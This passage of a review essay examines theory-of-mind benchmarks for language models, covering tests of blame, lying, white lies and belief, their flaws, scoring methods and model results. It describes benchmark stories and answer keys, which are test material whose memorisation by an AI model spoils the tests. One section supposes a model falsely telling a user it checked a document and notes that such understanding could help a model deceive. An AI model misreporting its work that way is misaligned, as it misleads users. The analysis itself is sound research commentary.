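| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
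| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The last four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They did better on the judgement question than the other large models, but more reasoning did not reliably help. Raising o1's effort setting increased its judgement score by less than one point, and the earlier o1-preview scored much higher. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model in the test, and later ones may well do better. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, answered every question correctly in 90% of CoMMET's text-complete stories about blame and lying.

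Part of the pattern in the table may come from how the test is built. In all 1,147 stories, the character is unaware of the problem, so the right answer to the first question is always "no" and the right answer to the third is always "reasonable". A model could therefore seem good at working out what people know just because it tends to say "no", and very bad at judging them just because it tends to disapprove.

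The small models' scores suggest that this matters. Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smallest language models, was right about the character's awareness 92% of the time, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B was right only 62%. It seems more likely that the smaller model tends to answer "no" than that it understands people better. This explanation is far-fetched for GPT-5, but ruling it out would require some stories in which the character does know.

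The prediction question has a different weakness. The wrong answer, "report the mouldy crisps", repeats the most noticeable words in the story, while the right answer, "pay for the crisps", doesn't. A model that tends to choose answers with familiar words is therefore likely to get this question wrong. This may be why GPT-3.5 was right only 8% of the time, far less often than if it had guessed.

Scores well below 50% on the judgement question mean that models favoured the wrong answer rather than guessing. Llama-3.1-405B said the character's behaviour was unreasonable nine times out of ten. In most of those cases, it had already correctly said, in answer to a separate question, that she didn't know about the problem. It either judged her by facts she didn't have or took the question to be about something else.

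Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from the same family, has a higher judgement score, 54.6%, but this is close to what guessing would give. It probably did not judge characters by first working out what they would do. In 33% of the stories it made the wrong prediction and the right judgement, and in 17% it did the reverse. We would expect almost the same figures from its overall scores, 34% and 17%, if its predictions and judgements were unrelated.

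### What "reasonable" might mean

Buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea, whatever the buyer knows. If a model interprets "was that reasonable?" as "was that a good thing to do?", it will answer "no" without misunderstanding Mary's state of mind. This would weaken the claim that models fail to apply the information they have about her.

*SimpleToM* gives two replies. The first is that people answer the question as intended. The paper reports human answers to all three questions for 50 of the stories, five from each kind of situation. People's accuracy stayed high and dropped much less than the models' between the first question and the third. If the word were very ambiguous, people should have been divided too.

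This is fairly good evidence about the word, but it comes from only 50 judgement questions, with one answer to each. The result also depends on what else people saw. If they answered all three questions about a story in order, the first would have reminded them that Mary was unaware, and we will see that a similar reminder helps models a great deal. The comparison would be fairest if each person answered only the judgement question.

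These 50 answers matter because the people who checked the stories were not asked whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. They confirmed that the hidden fact was unusual and hard to notice, and that the character would act differently if aware of it. The team assumed the behaviour was reasonable because it was what an unaware person would do.

That assumption is usually safe, but not always. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. The question is whether it was reasonable for the coworker to expect William to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning included the possibility that the coworker didn't know about the bite, but it still answered that expecting enthusiasm was unreasonable without allowing that William might have reasons to decline. The team counts this as an error, but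 it looks more like a defensible view about invitations.

The team's other reply is that different wordings gave similar results. They tried "was it wrong?" and offered "irresponsible" as an alternative to "reasonable". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B never scored above 30% with any of these. If the models scored low because they were answering a question about good and bad purchases, "wrong" should have helped, since hardly anyone would say that Mary did something wrong.

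But all of these wordings may mislead a model, because they mention both what the character did and what she would have done if she had known. In the mouldy-crisps story, the question describes Mary's choice as to "pay for the chips" and not "report the moldy chips". We normally only say that someone chose not to report a problem if they knew about it. The question therefore suggests that Mary knew about the mould, and a model that infers this will condemn her. People seem to cope with the odd wording, but it would be easy to test how much it affects models by asking only whether it was reasonable of Mary to pay.

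Even if the wording caused many of the wrong answers, they are still a problem. Someone who asks a model whether a person behaved reasonably will normally want it to consider what that person could have known. A model that does this only when the wording is just right will give unfair verdicts. *SimpleToM* gives the example of Alice, whose husband dies after she packs him a lunch containing carrots that nobody knows are contaminated. An AI judge that assumed she knew about the contamination could send an innocent person to prison.

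### Reminding models of what they know

If models know that Mary is unaware but don't use this, a reminder should help. The *SimpleToM* team showed each model the awareness question and its own answer before asking it to predict or judge. They also tried a general instruction to think step by step, and a more specific one that told the model to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. Judgement scores changed as follows:

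| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 39.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder of own answer | 42.2 | 25.8 | 84.1 |
| Think about awareness | 86.7 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and think about awareness | 94.7 | 90.7 | 96.5 |

The reminder helped much more with prediction, raising all three models above 80%. For judgement, it was enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for the other two. GPT-4o still called the character's behaviour unreasonable more often than not, even though its own statement that she was unaware appeared directly above the question. Llama-3.1-8B got worse, falling from 54.6% to 27.2%. It had been more or less guessing before, and the reminder seems to have made it consistently wrong.

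Step-by-step reasoning often fails because it overlooks what matters. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the model has to predict whether her neighbour will offer to help or keep away and call animal control. GPT-4o's reasoning was that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, that the neighbour would want to stay safe, and that he would therefore call animal control. Each step sounds sensible, but none addressed whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When the instruction mentioned awareness, GPT-4o's reasoning included the fact that he didn't know, and its answer was correct.

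High scores with the right help show that these models could make the judgement and that most of the stories are sound. They don't show why the models failed without help. The hint "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of" prompts a model to use the information it has about Mary, but it also makes clear that the question is about Mary's point of view. It would therefore help a model that had misread "reasonable" just as much as one that hadn't considered what Mary knew.

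The team also told the models at the outset to consider the mental states of everyone involved, without mentioning awareness. This should have suggested that the question was about Mary's point of view, but judgement scores changed by less than three points, which counts against the explanation that the models simply misread the question. The children in Paris showed a roughly similar pattern. Drawing their attention to what a character intended did not change how they judged accidents, but a more pointed instruction did.

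### Is the ability missing or unused?

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, try to find out whether models lack the ability to apply what they know about a character or have it and don't use it. They define the gap as a model's accuracy on explicit questions minus its accuracy on applied ones:

gap = accuracy(explicit) − accuracy(applied)

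On the set that includes the mouldy-crisps stories, Llama-3.1-8B was right about awareness 99.4% of the time, behaviour 28.9% and judgement 26.2%. The gap between its awareness score and the average of the other two (27.5%) is 71.9 points. It was nearly perfect at one task and poor at the other two, which its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show. By the same formula, the *SimpleToM* scores give GPT-5 a gap of about 46 points.

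The gap has to be read alongside the two accuracies, because a model that gets everything wrong has a gap of zero. A large gap can also mean either that a model fails to apply what it knows or that it tends to give the same answer every time. A model that always answered "no, she isn't aware" and "no, that wasn't reasonable" would get every awareness question right and every judgement question wrong. GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, came very close to this, with 100% on awareness and 3.1% on judgement.

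Saxena and colleagues also calculated the gap for two other benchmarks, OpenToM and DynToM, and found much smaller ones. In OpenToM, where the explicit questions are about characters' attitudes, no model had a gap above 9 points. In DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, Qwen-2.5-7B did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. These comparisons are less direct because, unlike the questions about Mary, the explicit and applied questions don't concern the same piece of knowledge. But they suggest that a large gap is not a general property of these models and may depend a good deal on the particular questions.

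The researchers gave three models several kinds of help to see how much of the gap it would close. One was the reminder, and another was a worked example in the prompt. For these stories, the example was a prediction question from the same kind of situation, with the correct answer. The researchers also briefly trained each model on the example, adjusting a small set of added weights in three steps and undoing the change before the next question.

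| | | Prediction | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No help | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| | Worked example | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| | Reminder and training | 69.7 | 33.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No help | 50.7 | 74.0 |
| | Worked example | 60.5 | 45.4 |
| | Reminder and training | 66.4 | 86.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | No help | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| | Worked example | 73.4 | 26.8 |
| | Reminder and training | 77.3 | 18.7 |

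Prediction improved in every case. This fits the view that the models had some ability they weren't using, especially since a reminder contains only what the model had already answered for itself. For Llama, the reminder alone accounted for most of the improvement, raising prediction to 63.2% before any training. A worked example is less clear evidence because it may teach the model which kind of answer is correct on the test. For Mary and everyone like her, the correct answer is always what an ordinary, unsuspecting person would do.

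The worked example more than doubled Llama's prediction score but roughly halved its judgement score, and Qwen's judgement score fell by almost 29 points. If the models drew on the same understanding of what the character knows to answer both questions, better predictions should have led to better judgements. The example may simply have taught the models how to answer prediction questions, which would explain the improvement but not why their judgements got worse. This result supports Saxena and colleagues' recommendation to report the two scores separately.

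The researchers do not claim to have shown which explanation is right. If help raises a model's score, the model can do better than its ordinary score suggests, but the help may have supplied part of what the model lacked. If the score doesn't rise, the help may only have been of the wrong kind. For example, GPT-oss-20B's judgement score rose from 26.8% to 42.2% when the worked example came from a different kind of situation, but this was still worse than guessing.

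The three models are small by current standards, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger models have the same gap. The *SimpleToM* results show that GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-405B had the same gap, at least on these stories, and that reminders helped Llama-3.1-405B. They don't show whether brief training would help models of that size, or whether worked examples would damage their judgements too.

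### One model, two scores

Two of the small models appear in both papers, with very different results on the same stories and without any special help:

| | | Awareness | Prediction | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | *SimpleToM* | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| | Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | *SimpleToM* | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| | Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |

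Llama's judgement score in the second paper is about half what it is in the first, while Qwen's is three times as high. Neither paper explains these changes, which are too large to be due to chance because each score comes from 1,147 questions.

The most likely cause is how the researchers obtained answers. In the first paper, the model had to write "(A)" or "(B)". Saxena and colleagues instead calculated the probability the model gave to each option's wording as a continuation of the prompt, and counted the more probable option as its answer. With the first method, a small model that nearly always writes "(A)" will score close to 50% if each letter is correct about half the time, however well it understands the story. Three other small models in the first paper scored between 49% and 50% on judgement, which is what such a habit would produce.

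The second method avoids this problem but favors shorter options. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the words in an option, so each extra word lowers the total, which gives "reasonable" an advantage over "not reasonable". That might have helped Qwen, but it can't explain why Llama's score went down, so the models must also differ in how much probability they assign to the two phrases, or in how they respond to other differences between the prompts.

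Which model judges people better therefore depends on the paper. Llama leads by 31 points in one and trails by 48 in the other. Qwen's gap between awareness and judgement also differs, at 53 points in the first paper and only 9 in the second. Large models are probably less prone to favouring particular answer letters, but their scores may still be affected. Llama-3.1-405B would be a good model to check, because its weights are public and researchers could score it both ways. If it still condemned Mary nine times out of ten, the scoring method could be ruled out as the reason.

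## Questions about lying

Mary's ignorance of the mould excuses what she did. What a character knew usually matters even more in a story about lying, because it determines whether they lied.

### Three parts of a lie

In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive someone. All three conditions are met when a child who has eaten the last biscuit says the dog took it. Definitions of lying differ over which conditions are necessary, so the choice of definition matters only when at least one is not met.

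The second part is the least disputed, since someone who believes what they say is at worst mistaken. The third is more debatable. A boy with chocolate round his mouth may deny touching the cake even though he knows his mother won't believe him. He can hardly expect to deceive her, but many people would still say he is lying.

Researchers also disagree about whether a lie has to be false. Suppose a girl wants to keep a friend away from the sweet shop. She thinks it is open and tells him it is closed, but it has in fact closed early. The usual definition in philosophy counts this as a lie, because she said something she believed to be false in order to deceive. Turri and Turri (2015), in *The truth about lying*, gave people stories like this and let them answer that the speaker had tried to lie but failed. Most people chose that answer, and Turri and Turri concluded that a lie, in the ordinary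 sense of the word, has to be false. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016) replied in *Lying despite telling the truth* that the choice of answers had steered people towards this view. In their own experiments, most people said such a speaker had lied.

### How children use the word

Young children can recognize false statements before they can reliably label them. *Right and righteous* (2013) tested 104 children aged 2 to 5, and even the youngest reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones. The older children could also label statements as "truth" and "lie", and this ability appeared together with a tendency to approve of truths and disapprove of lies.

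Young children apply the word "lie" broadly. In *Developmental changes in ideas about lying* (Peterson, Peterson and Seeto, 1983), five-year-olds often counted an honest wrong guess as a lie, and older participants did so less. *Lies and Truth* (Strichartz and Burton, 1990) compared 150 people in five groups, from nursery school to adulthood. Younger children mostly went by whether the statement was true, and adults by what the speaker believed. Strichartz and Burton think that people learn the word from a typical case, in which the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive, and that they gradually change how much weight they give to each part.

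A child who calls an honest mistake a lie may still understand what the speaker believed. In *Young children's conception of lying*, Wimmer, Gruber and Perner (1984) told children about a speaker who said something false because of a mistaken belief. Many of the children called this a lie, but they took his good intentions into account when deciding whether he deserved reward or punishment. They understood enough about his mind to excuse him, but used the word "lie" differently from adults.

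A tester who asks a five-year-old "is she lying?" is therefore partly testing vocabulary. "Should she get in trouble?" might be a better question at that age, although the answer also depends on the child's views on punishment. Studies that ask about blame find that children consider intentions from quite an early age. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* cites a study of American children aged 3 to 13, who judged unintentional false claims less blameworthy than deliberate lies. The older children paid more attention to the speaker's harmless intentions and less to the falsehood itself.

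Whether children approve of a statement can also affect whether they call it a lie. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, Chinese four- and five-year-olds were more inclined to regard an untrue statement as the truth if it was meant to benefit both sides than if it was meant to benefit only the speaker. Some seem to have reasoned that a good deed couldn't be a lie.

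Children can also disapprove of a false statement that deceives nobody. In *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* (Fedra and Schmidt, 2018), 24 four- and five-year-olds watched a toy elephant make a mistake such as calling a spoon a cat. The experimenter had announced that if the elephant said something wrong, she would take away an owl's treasured gems or, in another version, put away a paper ball, which would make nobody sad. On a scale from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad), the children rated the false statement 3.29 on average when the owl would lose her gems and 2.54 when only the paper ball would be put away.

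Fedra and Schmidt treat this as a response to consequences, but the elephant had repeated aloud what would happen before she made the statement. The children may have thought less of her for knowing that her mistake would hurt the owl, although none of them gave her intentions as a reason. In a second experiment, the false statement always led to harm, and children judged it more harshly when the elephant wanted that harm. So if a tester asks a child whether it was bad to say something, the answer may not show whether the child thinks it was a lie.

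### The gold sticker

CoMMET's example of "moral reasoning with deception" is about a different Leo from the boy in the toy shop. Mrs. Green leaves a gold sticker on her desk as a prize for Mia. While she is out of the room, Leo hides it in his pocket. When Mrs. Green asks him if he knows where it went, he answers, "No, maybe the wind blew it out the window." Mia comes for her prize, and Mrs. Green tells her that the wind must have taken it. Leo then feels guilty and puts the sticker back, but a gust of wind carries it out of the window.

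Three of the seven questions are about lying. The model has to say whether Leo is lying (yes), whether Mrs. Green is lying (no), and, after the gust, whether Leo was lying earlier (yes). It must explain its second and third answers. Two more check that the model knows the sticker hasn't gone out of the window, and the last two are about how Mia feels.

We can sort the characters' statements by whether they were true and whether the speaker believed them:

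| | Speaker believes it is true | Speaker believes it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is false | Mrs. Green to Mia | Leo to Mrs. Green |
| Statement is true | Nobody | Nobody |

The top row is well designed. Leo and Mrs. Green give almost the same false account of the sticker, but they differ in what they believe. A model that treats every false statement as a lie, as many five-year-olds do, will wrongly label Mrs. Green a liar. The model also has to answer first that the sticker isn't outside, which should make this mistake more likely.

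However, a model could use an even simpler rule, that the culprit is the liar. Leo took the sticker and Mrs. Green didn't, so this rule gives the right verdict on all three questions about lying without considering what either of them believes. A model could easily pick it up from children's stories, in which the character who steals something is usually the one who lies about it.

Only a model's explanations could show that it relies on this rule, and the first question doesn't ask for an explanation. For Mrs. Green, the expected explanation is that she doesn't know Leo has the sticker and thinks the wind took it, so "Because she didn't steal it" should count as wrong. "Because she is only repeating what Leo told her" is harder to mark, because it is a sensible defence of Mrs. Green but leaves out whether she believed him.

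The explanation for the last question provides less protection. The expected reason is that the sticker was in Leo's pocket when he spoke. Leo obviously knew this, but the model doesn't have to mention it, so a model that counts any statement that was false at the time as a lie would still give the expected answer. Of the three questions about lying, only the one about Mrs. Green requires the model to mention what a character knows or believes.

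The wording of the last question also has a small problem. Leo's "no" is plainly a lie, because he knows where the sticker is. But he only suggests that the wind *may* have taken it, and the question treats this as a definite statement. A careful model might reply that he lied about not knowing and only suggested that the wind might have taken the sticker. That answer would show a better grasp of Leo's deception than the one in the key, but the marker would have to notice this.

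The question would be a better test of whether a model understands lying if Mrs. Green knew the truth. Suppose she sees the sticker in Leo's pocket but still tells Mia that the wind took it, to spare him embarrassment. She is then lying, although she has stolen nothing, so a model that answers by naming the culprit will be wrong.

### A true statement meant to deceive

Leo said that the sticker had already gone out of the window. His statement was false when he made it, and the gust of wind that later carried the sticker out doesn't change that, so the ending doesn't fill the empty cell at the bottom right of the table. The last question tests whether a model can keep track of when things happened. A model that compares Leo's words with the end of the story will wrongly conclude that he didn't lie.

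Filling that cell would require the sticker to slip out of Leo's pocket and blow away before he speaks, without his noticing. He would then be telling the truth while trying to deceive Mrs. Green. This version would be useful because a model that relies on the facts would find nothing suspicious, while one that relies on Leo's beliefs would detect the attempted deception. The culprit rule would still point to Leo, so a tester would need to combine this change with others.

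The question "Did Leo lie?" has no agreed answer in this case. Turri and Turri would say he tried to lie and failed, while Wiegmann and colleagues would say he lied. A model could therefore understand Leo perfectly and still give an answer that doesn't match the answer key. A tester can avoid this problem by asking whether Leo was trying to trick Mrs. Green, because both sides would say yes.

Psychologists have used cases like this for decades. Wimmer and Perner's story is the same kind of case, since a mistaken character tries to mislead his rival but sends him to the true location. Peterson (1995), in *The Role of Perceived Intention to Deceive*, showed 89 children aged 5 to 8 and 87 adults stories in which characters said true or false things in various states of mind. Varying truth and belief separately lets researchers see which of them a person's judgement depends on.

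Chen and colleagues don't report a separate score for lying. They combine the stories about lying with the ones about blame, so either kind could be the reason for a model's high or low score.

### Lies and double bluffs in the Strange Stories

The Strange Stories, which Francesca Happé published in 1994, include several kinds of deception. In one story, a girl hopes for a rabbit for Christmas and gets a pile of books, but tells her parents that she is happy with them. The tester asks whether this is true, and then why she says it. The first answer is "no", and the second is that she doesn't want to hurt her parents' feelings. The first question is only about the facts, so the second is needed to distinguish a kind lie from a mistake.

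Another story involves a double bluff, in which someone tells the truth because they expect the listener to assume they are lying. The statement is true and the speaker believes it, so it belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table with ordinary honest remarks. It is deceptive because the speaker intends to mislead, and intention is the third part of a lie. To recognise this, a reader has to work out what the speaker expects the listener to think.

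In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) gave seven Strange Stories to 11 models and to 37 children aged 7 and 8 at schools in the Netherlands. The stories became harder, from a simple lie to a double bluff, with a white lie in the middle. Each story was worth three points, one for the short answer and up to two for the explanation. GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on all seven. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did about as well as the children on the simple lie, and their scores fell somewhat on the harder stories, though less than the children's did.

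The original stories were probably in the models' training text, so van Duijn and colleagues also wrote one set with different names and objects and another with entirely new plots. The changes made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. This is good evidence that the models hadn't just memorised the answers, especially since new plots lowered even GPT-4's scores on the Sally and Anne stories. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and online discussions contain many examples of jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings for models to learn from, but fewer of working out where someone will look for a ball.

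The comparison with children is less impressive than it sounds, because the children had to read the stories on a screen and type their explanations. They averaged only 45% on the ordinary Sally and Anne task, which most children of that age can do. If answering had been easier, they might have done better on the Strange Stories too. Each set also had only one plot for each kind of deception, so the results are weak evidence about lying in general.

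These models are now far out of date. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, up to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max from late 2025, on 46 kinds of multiple-choice task, including stories about lies and double bluffs. The best models scored over 80% overall. In non-literal communication, the category that includes white lies and sarcasm in the ATOMS classification, most of the models' scores were between 80% and 95%. On kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks, accuracy on individual questions clustered between 90% and 100%.

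Short multiple-choice stories about deception are therefore probably now too easy to be much of a test for the best models. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the stories in *CogToM*, which might have helped it, but other models also scored highly. Longer stories, in which several people know different things, leave more room for mistakes.

### White lies in conversation

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 100 conversations, each containing a white lie. People wrote the outlines, and GPT-4o turned them into dialogues, which average about 33 turns. In a typical one, someone wants to refuse an invitation without causing offence, so she says she has a reservation that night. Other lies hide a mistake, boost someone's confidence, comfort someone after a death or keep a child believing in Santa Claus.

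Each conversation has up to four roles. The liar and any accomplice know the truth and the reason for the lie. An observer knows the truth but not the reason, and the target hears only the lie. Liu and colleagues created these differences by having characters leave for a while so that the others could talk without them. The characters learn everything they know during the conversation, so a model can in principle work out who knows what.

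Models answer the two questions from the Strange Stories, whether the statement is true and why the speaker made it. They also say which characters would be in a position to tell the white lie and which could see through it. These last two questions are valuable because the culprit rule doesn't help with them. A model has to consider what each character learned, including characters who never say anything false.

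Liu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. The best of them answered both Strange Stories questions correctly less than half the time. Twelve people tested on 15 of the conversations scored over 85% on every kind of question. The gap is probably real, but the comparison favours people on the question of whether the statement was true, because they only had to choose between two answers, while the models' main results come from a version with more options.

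How clearly a conversation revealed the truth made a large difference. In the example of the invitation, the speaker may admit to someone else that she has no reservation. She may say only that she hasn't decided what to do tonight. Or she may say nothing about her evening, so that the model has to infer the lie from her wish to refuse politely. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models:

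| | | Truth stated | Truth left vague | Truth not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Is it true? | 79 | 70 | 61 |
| | Why say it? | 56 | 59 | 43 |
| | Who could see through it? | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Is it true? | 79 | 52 | 35 |
| | Why say it? | 88 | 67 | 65 |
| | Who could see through it? | 26 | 19 | 39 |

When the conversation didn't reveal the truth, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right reason for the lie almost twice as often as it recognised that the statement was false. Liu and colleagues infer that models detect lies mainly by spotting contradictions and have trouble inferring them from a motive. That is plausible, but caution could also explain some of the errors. Someone who wants to turn down an invitation and says she has a reservation may be telling the truth, so a model might avoid calling her statement false when nothing contradicts it.

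Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 was better at saying who could see through the lie in conversations that left out the truth because it was less confused about who had access to what. But the percentages correspond to 9 correct answers out of 34 when the conversation stated the truth and 9 out of 23 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The generally low scores on this question are a much more reliable result. Models had to list exactly the right characters, which is hard to do by guessing, but people answered in the same format and did well.

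General knowledge helped the models with some of the lies, and they did especially well on those about Santa Claus and on comforting stories about death. A model can tell that a statement about Santa is false without following the conversation, much as it can guess that a fork is in the kitchen, but it can't use general knowledge to tell that someone has invented a dinner reservation.

When models had to explain the lie in their own words, their scores fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right reason 75% of the time from a list, but gave it in only 26% to 36% of its free answers, depending on how Liu and colleagues scored them. GPT-4o's score fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. The options probably gave away part of the answer, but the scoring may also have contributed to the drop, because all three methods matched each free answer to the closest option on the list. The methods sometimes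 produced very different scores. The model Qwen2.5-72B scored 10% when the method counted shared words and 25% when another model judged the answers.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. OpenAI's reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o, while DeepSeek's did better than DeepSeek-V3 on most kinds of question. These models are all old now, and the results for *CogToM* suggest newer ones might do considerably better. But *CogToM* uses short scenes, so it doesn't show whether newer models can follow who knows what through a long conversation.

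The kind of lie may also matter. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* treats stories about ordinary lies and double bluffs as tests of reasoning about beliefs and intentions, but stories about white lies as tests of reasoning about feelings. A model that does badly on *TactfulToM* because it misses why someone wanted to be kind might still do well on Leo's story, where the motive is easy to see.

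### When the user is the one who is wrong

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether models can separate a person's belief from the truth, using short statements instead of stories. An expanded 2025 version tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, the user makes a claim beginning with "I believe that" and then asks the model whether the user believes it. The correct answer is always "yes", whether or not the claim is true.

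Models often failed to acknowledge a speaker's belief when it was false. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that this is a myth and doesn't acknowledge that he believes it.

The size of the problem depends on whose belief it is. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports the following averages, with models released from May 2024 onwards counted as newer:

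| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| User's belief: less likely to acknowledge it if false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Another person's belief: drop in accuracy if false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The second row is the relevant one for Leo and Mrs. Green. Newer models had little trouble acknowledging that someone called Mary believed something false. This was easier than the task in Leo's story, because the question stated Mary's belief, whereas a model has to infer Mrs. Green's from what she saw and heard. But the result suggests that the models' failures with users' beliefs don't extend to characters in a story.

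Models probably fail in those cases because they interpret the question as a request to check the claim. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested this idea on 10 models with publicly available weights, using 1,000 claims, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain".

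With "I seriously doubt", however, the gap reversed, and models did about 14 points better when the claim was false. This makes sense if models tend to correct users who are wrong, since a user who doubts a true claim is also wrong. The models seem to have been responding to the user's error rather than to whether the claim was false.

The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In a sample, 43% of it was mainly about whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, models that reasoned in this way were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The wording of a question might have caused both the fact-checking and the wrong answer, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims changed as follows:

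| Instruction about fact-checking | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Model must check the claim | 37.2% |
| Model may check the claim | 56.8% |
| Model must not check the claim | 80.7% |

Accuracy improved a little even when the models were told they could check the claim. Perhaps mentioning fact-checking made it clearer that the question wasn't about whether the claim was true. The large improvement in the last row shows that the models could usually report the user's belief once they understood that was all they had to do. But they may not have reasoned about the user's mind, since they could have answered correctly just by repeating the user's words.

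The habit of checking a claim before considering who made it would also lead a model to accuse Mrs. Green of lying. Nguyen and Salim did not test stories or questions about lying, but their method would be easy to adapt. A tester could ask models whether Mrs. Green is lying, once with an instruction to ignore where the sticker really is and once without it. If the instruction made models less likely to accuse her, their mistake would probably have come from fact-checking.

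### Judging a liar and being honest

All of these tests measure how a model judges someone else's statement, not whether the model itself is honest, and success at one is no evidence of the other. A model could correctly explain why Leo was lying and then tell a user that it had checked a document it never opened. A model that wrongly accuses Mrs. Green might still never say anything it had reason to think was false.

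Understanding lies could even make a model better at telling them. Wimmer and Perner's character could mislead his rival only by thinking about what the rival would do with the information, and a model would need to do something similar to deceive a user. The same understanding would help it avoid misleading people by accident, so a high score on these stories is neither reassuring nor alarming.

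Liu and colleagues ask whether language models should understand white lies only to interpret what people do, or also to tell them. They don't advocate telling them, and their benchmark doesn't test whether models do. A model that recognises that the girl with the books wanted to protect her parents' feelings might or might not lie to a user who has written a bad poem and hopes for praise. To find out, a tester would have to show the model the poem and compare what it tells the poet with what it says about the poem when nobody's feelings are at stake.

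## Questions about guilt, hurt feelings and tactless remarks

How someone feels usually depends on what they want and what they believe. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 2,860 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, includes a story about a boy who gets a bicycle for his birthday. He is disappointed, although we would expect him to be happy, because he was hoping for a computer. Beliefs can matter just as much. A girl whose prize is safe will be sad if she thinks it is gone, so a listener who knows what she wants can sometimes work out from her sadness what she believes.

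### Why Mia is sad

In CoMMET's sticker story, Mia hears that the wind has taken her prize, a sticker that is actually in Leo's pocket. The model has to say whether she feels sad or fine, and then explain why she is sad even though the sticker is safe. The expected explanation is that she thought it was lost forever.

The first question can be answered without considering Mia's beliefs, because she won a prize and doesn't have it, which would upset most children. If she had seen Leo take it, she would probably be just as unhappy, and angry as well.

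The second question is better because the expected explanation mentions Mia's false belief. But the words "even though" are a strong hint to look for something she doesn't know. "Safe" is also a questionable description of a stolen sticker. A model could reasonably answer that Mia is sad because she can't have her prize, which would be true whatever she believed about the wind.

One could easily write a version in which the answer depends on what Mia believes. Suppose Leo is only looking after the sticker so that he can surprise her with it later. The sticker is in the same pocket either way, but Mia should feel fine if he whispers this to her and sad if he doesn't.

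CoMMET's sarcasm stories already include both sincere and sarcastic remarks. A child says something like "Mmm, my favorite" in a happy or an unhappy situation, and the model has to explain the remark and say how the child feels. Chen and colleagues report that even GPT-5.4 got some of the sarcastic stories wrong. LLaMA 3.2 11B, a small model from Meta, got under 5% of them right. In an earlier version of the paper, it got nearly half of the sarcastic and sincere stories right when they were counted together, so it must have done far better on the sincere ones and seems to have taken the sarcastic remarks literally.

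The stories that CoMMET classifies simply as "emotion" are easier. Each describes something that once happened to a child, and the model has to predict how the child would feel and act if it happened again. Nearly all the models do well on these, but they only have to connect a past experience with a similar one, and the child doesn't need to be mistaken about anything.

### What guilt requires

Someone can be sad about a loss without thinking that anyone caused it, but to feel guilty, a person normally has to believe that they did something wrong or were responsible for some harm. A man who serves his friend a soup containing nuts, not knowing that she is allergic, has no reason to feel guilty until he finds out. A girl who thinks the dog escaped because she left the gate open may feel guilty, even though it actually got out through a hole in the fence.

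The sticker story may include a case of mistaken guilt. Mrs. Green "feels bad" when she tells Mia that the sticker is gone. She had left it on her desk when she went out of the room, and she thinks the wind took it. If she blames herself for leaving it there, she feels guilty about an accident that never happened. Or she may just be sorry for Mia. A good test of whether a model understands her position would be to ask why she feels bad, and whether she would still feel that way if she knew what Leo had done.

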